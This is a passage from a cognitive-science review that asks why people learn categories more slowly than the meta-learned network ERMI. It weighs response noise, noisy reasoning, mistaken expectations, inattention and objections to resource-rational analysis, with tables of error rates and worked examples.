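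Group averages could hide this difference. If half the participants use the first feature and half use the third, their answers split evenly on four of the rockets, the same four on which the network's early outputs are weakest. Seeing the difference requires looking at each person's answers, because a person who uses one feature should be confidently wrong about some rockets from the start.

Slow connections are a better explanation when combined with a faster search for rules, as in Russin and colleagues' networks. A person could begin with a rule about one feature and hold it in mind while the connections slowly learn the rest. The rule would also slow learning in the connections. "First digit 0 means A" is right about seven of the nine practice rockets, so only the other two would produce large errors and change the connections much.

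This would reproduce the order in which people learn, with single features first and several features later, and it would lengthen the delay for people who find a good rule early. Nobody has trained such a network on the rockets, but experimenters could test the prediction with people. They could tell half the participants at the start that the first feature is usually a good guide. Those participants should make fewer errors in the first few blocks and, if the account is right, take longer than the others to reach the later pattern on the new rockets.

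## Other explanations of the gap

People might learn more slowly than ERMI even if they matched it in memory, attention and how fast their connections change. They may come to the laboratory expecting a different kind of problem, answer partly at random, expect the right answers to change, or not try very hard. Any of these could make ERMI an unfair standard or explain the gap just as well as a computational limit does.

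### Expecting a different problem

A network can do better or worse than people depending on the tasks it was trained on, even if its capacity stays the same. Besides the network trained on straight-boundary tasks, Jagadish and colleagues trained two more transformers of ERMI's size, one on tasks labelled by small random neural networks and one on tasks drawn from Anderson's clustering model. They tested all three on Shepard's problems, with the decision noise set to match people as closely as possible. The table gives average error rates in per cent over fifteen blocks.

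| Problem | People | Straight boundaries | Random networks | Anderson's clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 13.3 |
| Type 2 | 5.7 | 40.9 | 34.1 | 22.2 |
| Type 3 | 10.2 | 24.0 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
| Type 4 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| Type 5 | 12.1 | 28.8 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| Type 6 | 20.5 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 33.6 |

The network trained on Anderson's clusters makes more errors than people on every problem. If the group had used it as the standard, they would have concluded that people do better than a near-optimal learner. ERMI is a better standard because its training tasks look more like real ones. Type 2 is also harder than Types 3, 4 and 5 for all three networks, but easier for people. So the wrong expectations can make a learner slow, but none of these networks has the same pattern of difficulty as people.

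In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) similarly argue that seemingly irrational behaviour in addiction can come from sound inference that starts from unusual beliefs.

ERMI trained only on tasks with no more than two categories and with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it starts an experiment already set up for two categories and a short list of relevant numbers. A person looking at a drawing of a rocket may also wonder whether its outline matters or whether the answers follow a sequence.

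This extra uncertainty slows a learner with perfect memory only slightly. If one feature decides the category, an ideal learner needs about four examples to find it among four features and about eight to find it among 64. A learner that remembers one rule at a time and replaces it at random needs 7 examples with four features and 127 with 64. Having to find the relevant features therefore causes a long delay only when the learner also has a small memory.

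ERMI may also have learned to rely on exact repeats. Claude 2's tasks had at most about 200 items, too few for the longer experiments, so the group drew items with replacement for the rocket and made-up-word comparisons. With 200 items and 300 draws, nearly half the trials repeat an earlier item, always with the same label. A network trained this way can learn that a repeated item keeps its label, even in tasks where similar items often have different labels. People have less reason to assume this because they rarely meet exactly the same thing twice.

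This could give ERMI a head start on the rockets and the words, which repeat in every block. It is unlikely to be the main reason for ERMI's speed, because ERMI also learned nearly three times as fast as people on Shepard's problems, for which the group describes no resampling. Retraining ERMI on tasks in which a repeated item sometimes changes its label would show how much the head start helps.

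A learner with perfect memory and unlimited computation who trusts the feedback learns nothing new after the first block of nine trials. Their predictions for the seven new rockets would therefore stop changing at that point, whatever they expected beforehand. People's answers kept changing for much longer, and prior expectations can explain this only if they include doubts about the feedback.

Doubts about the feedback would have to be extreme to explain such slow learning. Suppose a student is 99 per cent sure that Smith and Minda's exception word 111101 belongs with the words it resembles, and believes that the feedback is right 80 per cent of the time. Each correction multiplies the odds of the true category by four, so four corrections are enough to change the student's mind. If the student believes the feedback is right 60 per cent of the time, it takes twelve. The real students were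 still getting the exceptions wrong after sixteen. For a student who started out 99 per cent sure to do the same, they would have to think the feedback was right less than about 57 per cent of the time.

Two earlier results also count against this explanation. If people learned slowly because they expected the wrong kind of problem, they should get faster over a series of similar problems, but the Marburg students who predicted alien sports results did not improve across 30 tasks. Collins's participants learned a few pictures almost perfectly and six much more slowly, although the problem was otherwise the same. A mistaken idea of the problem should have slowed them with a few pictures too.

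### Answering at random

A person can know the answer and still press the wrong key. To allow for this, Jagadish and colleagues convert a network's output into a probability with

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

where z is the network's evidence for category A, measured as the logarithm of the odds, and β is the inverse temperature. During training β was 1, so the network's confidence counted in full. Afterwards the group adjusted only β to match people. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss.

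| Experiment | β | 95 per cent confidence becomes | How the group chose β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard's problems | 0.4 | 76 per cent | Closest match to people's learning curves |
| Made-up words | 0.09 on average | 57 per cent | Fitted to each of 60 people who repeated the experiment |
| Rockets | 0.9 | 93 per cent | Closest match to people's answers about the new rockets after 32 blocks |

It is hard to believe that people answer ten times as randomly about words as about rockets. At β = 0.09, the network's probability for the right answer would have to be within one part in 40 billion of certainty for it to choose that answer 90 per cent of the time. The three networks' confidence may be on different scales, which could explain the low β. The low β may also compensate for how quickly ERMI learns. If ERMI's predictions are already certain for an exception word that people haven't learned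 yet, only a lower β can bring them closer to people's answers.

Constant noise of this kind can weaken a pattern without delaying it. Multiplying z by a positive number never changes its sign, so if ERMI favours A for some rocket after two blocks, it favours A at every β above zero. Noise can't produce the early stage of human learning either. Someone who goes by the first feature puts rocket 1100 in B, but most people later put it in A. Adding noise to the later pattern would never make B the more likely choice for that rocket.

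Noise can make a learner take longer to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Lower values of β mean more noise. If the evidence z grows by 1 in every block, the learner reaches 90 per cent accuracy after 2.2 blocks when β is 1, 5.5 when β is 0.4 and 24 when β is 0.09. Noise has this effect only if the evidence keeps growing. ERMI's error on Shepard's problems stopped falling after four blocks, so more noise there would mostly raise its final error.

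Constant noise can explain little of the gap. People stopped making errors on Type 1 after 64 trials, so they can press the right key reliably once they know the answer. ERMI makes more errors than people on Type 1 and fewer on Type 6. More noise would improve the match on Type 6 but worsen it on Type 1, and less noise would do the reverse.

### Noise in the reasoning itself

Randomness can also enter while a person is working out the answer. *Noise in Cognition* (2025) calls this computational noise, as distinct from noise in the senses or in the response.

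Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, separated the three in 63 people. On each trial, participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, about three per second, and then said which of two "decks" (three in some sessions) the patterns all came from. Each deck had a typical tilt, but individual patterns varied widely around it. The best method is to add up how strongly each pattern favours each deck.

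The unexplained variation in people's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of patterns. Noise in the response could not be the main source of this variation, because it is added only once per trial, whereas noise in seeing or weighing the patterns is added with each pattern.

Poor eyesight could not explain the gap either. It would fit the data only if people needed a difference of about 20 degrees to tell two tilts apart, but they needed just 2.4 degrees when the researchers asked only about the last pattern. In a model with all three kinds of noise, noise in the reasoning accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in one experiment and 96 per cent in another.

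The researchers showed each sequence twice, far enough apart that nobody noticed. This let them distinguish fixed biases, which produce the same mistake both times, from noisy reasoning, which often produces two different answers. About a third of the shortfall came from fixed biases, such as giving recent patterns too much weight. The other two-thirds came from random noise, which made people lose about 30 per cent of the information in each pattern.

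This kind of noise slows learning, unlike noise in the response, because it has the same effect as seeing fewer examples. If each example is worth 70 per cent of its true value, a person needs about 1.4 times as many, well short of the factor of three or more between people and ERMI. The comparison is also loose because the tasks differ. A coloured ring showed the decks' typical tilts throughout, so participants were applying categories they already knew. They also had a third of a second per pattern, while people sorting rockets had no time limit.

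This noise may be a result of limited computation rather than a rival explanation. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that it could come from a bottleneck that processes patterns one at a time, memory that drifts over time, or a brain that estimates probabilities from a few samples. All three are limits on computation. Showing the patterns faster would help to tell them apart, because it should add noise if there is a bottleneck and reduce it if memory drifts.

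Other possible sources have less to do with capacity. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) lists the influence of previous trials, changes in arousal and random shifts in where people draw the line between two answers.

Fitted noise can also hide the effects of a memory limit. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* (2023), memory load affected people's learning rate and how random their choices were. A researcher who attributed that randomness to carelessness would miss part of the effect of limited memory.

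Decision noise could also be mistaken for a limit on computation. In *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* (2024), 93 people aged 12 to 42 did three learning tasks. Of the fitted parameters, only noise was strongly correlated across the tasks, and it statistically accounted for age-related gains in more sophisticated choices. Binz and Schulz had compared a similar change with age to an increase in description length, but a decrease in noise might also explain it.

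People may also fail to allow for their own noise. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019, *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*) ran six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a group of striped patterns. They argue that people allow for noise in their vision but not for the noise they add when combining several pieces of information. Someone who makes this mistake would trust a muddled first impression of a category too much and be slow to give it up.

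### Expecting things to change

A learner who thinks the right answers may change should give old examples less weight. This can be sensible, but it looks like forgetting and produces nearly the same behaviour as one kind of computational limit.

In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024), the researchers assume that precise beliefs are costly to hold. If λ is the size of the cost, the best belief after each observation is

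$$\text{new belief}\;\propto\;\left(\text{old belief}\times\text{likelihood}\right)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

The likelihood is the probability of the observation under each possibility. The exponent applies again on every trial, so an old example's influence keeps shrinking. With λ = 0.05, an example loses half its weight in 14 trials, and all past examples together never count for more than 20 new ones. The researchers point out that a similar fading count approximates the behaviour of someone who has no such limit on computation but expects the world to change. A good fit to people's answers therefore can't show whether they learn this way because of limited computation or because they expect change.

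Neither version by itself explains a long, slow improvement. Twenty examples are about two showings of each of the nine rockets. A learner with this discount reaches 90 per cent of that total in about 50 trials, and further practice adds almost nothing. Constant discounting lowers the best performance a learner can reach, but people kept improving for hundreds of trials.

A learner might instead start out expecting change and gradually realise that nothing is changing. For example, someone might think it 90 per cent likely that the labels change on one trial in ten, and 10 per cent likely that they never change. If any change would be obvious, the two possibilities become equally likely after 21 trials without one, and after 42 the odds are about nine to one that the labels are fixed. If the learner expected a change on only one trial in a hundred, reaching even odds would take about 219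 trials, but they would hardly discount old examples in the meantime. So an expectation strong enough to slow learning much should soon disappear, at least in someone who reasons correctly.

Drugowitsch and colleagues found that participants leaned slightly towards whichever deck had been correct on the previous trial, although the order was random. They also offer an explanation for the extra weight people gave to recent patterns that doesn't assume people expected change. If each step of reasoning adds noise, the latest information deserves more trust because it has gone through the fewest steps.

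### Not trying very hard

A lapse is a trial on which the person's answer doesn't depend on the item, because they were daydreaming or guessing. If people lapse on a fifth of trials and guess between two categories, they can't be right more than 90 per cent of the time. Lapses therefore lower the highest accuracy people can reach, but they slow learning only if people also ignore the feedback on those trials.

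Inattention would have to be severe to explain the rocket result. Someone who paid attention to one trial in eight would need 144 trials to take in what ERMI takes in over 18. But that person would be guessing on the other seven and could be right at most about 56 per cent of the time. Drugowitsch and colleagues also argue against inattention and fatigue in their task. Their model allowed for lapses, people's eyesight scores were normal, and accuracy neither rose nor fell during the sessions.

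People might also stop trying once they are doing well enough. A student with nothing at stake may settle for a one-feature rule and not bother to memorise the two rockets it gets wrong. This would be harder to detect, because a student who can't memorise them would make the same errors. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* (2020) reports that behaviour after a correct answer was similar across data sets, but behaviour after an error varied widely. It notes that errors can come from inattention, poor motivation or deliberate exploration.

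Low effort isn't clearly an alternative to the resource-rational account, which already weighs mental effort against reward and so predicts that people will think less when little is at stake. The important question is whether people could learn faster if they wanted to, and the experiments on memory load did not test this by varying the pay.

### Objections to the resource-rational method

Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the resource-rational approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so models of different abilities often share no limits.

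*Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (2021) compares two penalties on inference. A penalty on precise beliefs makes estimated probabilities less extreme than the true ones, as some experiments on risky choices have found. A penalty on unpredictability makes the learner underestimate rare events, as people do when they learn the odds from experience. A modeller who could choose the penalty after seeing the data could therefore explain either bias. The paper doesn't try to settle which penalty applies to people, and it calls for experiments in which the two predictions differ.

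Lieder and Griffiths reply that the method does restrict what a modeller may assume, because any assumed limit should have empirical support or be tested. They also disagree that all limits should take one form, since a shortage of time differs from a small working memory. Requiring support or a test is reasonable, but it depends on researchers measuring the limit separately, which they have done for few models of slow learning.

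Dimov (2020) argues in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis* that it is difficult to isolate the limits of one part of the mind, because even the simplest behaviour draws on most of it. Lieder and Griffiths agree that this is a bottleneck. They add that assuming people use their resources well can help, because otherwise the same errors could come from a tight limit or a poor strategy. That assumption may be useful for generating hypotheses, but it can't help decide whether a limit causes slow learning, because anyone who makes it will interpret every delay as a shortage of capacity.

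Gigerenzer and Todd thought that finding the best use of limited resources could itself be too hard. The usual reply is that evolution and experience have already found it. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this reply only moves the difficulty elsewhere. They describe evolution as a search for a mind that does well enough on average in the situations it meets while staying within a limit on the resources it uses, and they prove that this search is NP-hard.

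An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This proof uses a puzzle about teams of three, in which the task is to pick teams from a long list so that everybody is on exactly one. If evolution could always find a good resource-limited mind quickly, the same procedure would solve every such puzzle quickly. The difficulty remains even if evolution uses random variation or only has to find a mind that is good enough.

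Rich and colleagues find that a perfectly rational mind is easy to evolve, because a short program that lists every action and picks the best one is easy to find. But this program would take impossibly long to run.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) considered the possible reply that people only behave "as if" they had solved the problem. They examined five meanings of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the difficulty.

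Approximation doesn't always help either. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to you if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while going without one is worth 2 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Always carrying the umbrella guarantees at least 60 per cent of the best possible result. Liu proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even 61 per cent after every forecast if the forecast can come from any process, however complicated.

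Lieder and Griffiths reply that they expect only that simple methods work well on average in the situations people have adapted to. They call making the best trade-off every time an unattainable ideal.

The proofs deal with the hardest cases and with methods that must work every time, and Rich and colleagues suspect that most real-world problems are easier. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that human minds are as good as their limits allow. It matters little for a model of the rocket experiment, because there are only 65,536 ways to sort sixteen rockets into two categories, and a computer can check them all.

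### Where the explanations disagree

A good fit to old data rarely separates these explanations, but they predict different effects when an experimenter changes the conditions.

| Explanation | Earlier examples stay on display | Tenth problem of the same kind | Higher pay | People learn that the labels are correct and never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small memory | Much faster | As slow as the first | Little change | No change |
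| Expecting a different problem | Little change | Much faster | No change | Faster, if they doubted the feedback |
| Random responses | No change | No change | Fewer errors, if people were careless | No change |
| Noisy reasoning | Faster, because they can check again | No change | Little change | No change |
| Expecting change | Little change, because old examples count for less | Faster | No change | Much faster |
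| Low effort | Faster, if looking is less work | Slower, from boredom | Much faster | No change |

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) recommends fitting every candidate strategy both with and without imprecise computation, to avoid mistaking a poor strategy for noise or the reverse. Researchers could do the same for the rocket task by testing each set of expectations with a small memory and with an unlimited one.

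Such combinations matter because two causes may work together. With 64 possible features, the learner that remembers one rule at a time needs 127 examples on average. Displaying all earlier examples would reduce that to about 8 at best, telling the learner which four features to consider would reduce it to 7, and doing both would reduce it to about 4. If people are slow because they search many rules with a small memory, either kind of help alone should therefore remove nearly all of the delay, whereas if memory and expectations each caused a separate part of the delay, each kind of help would remove only its own part.
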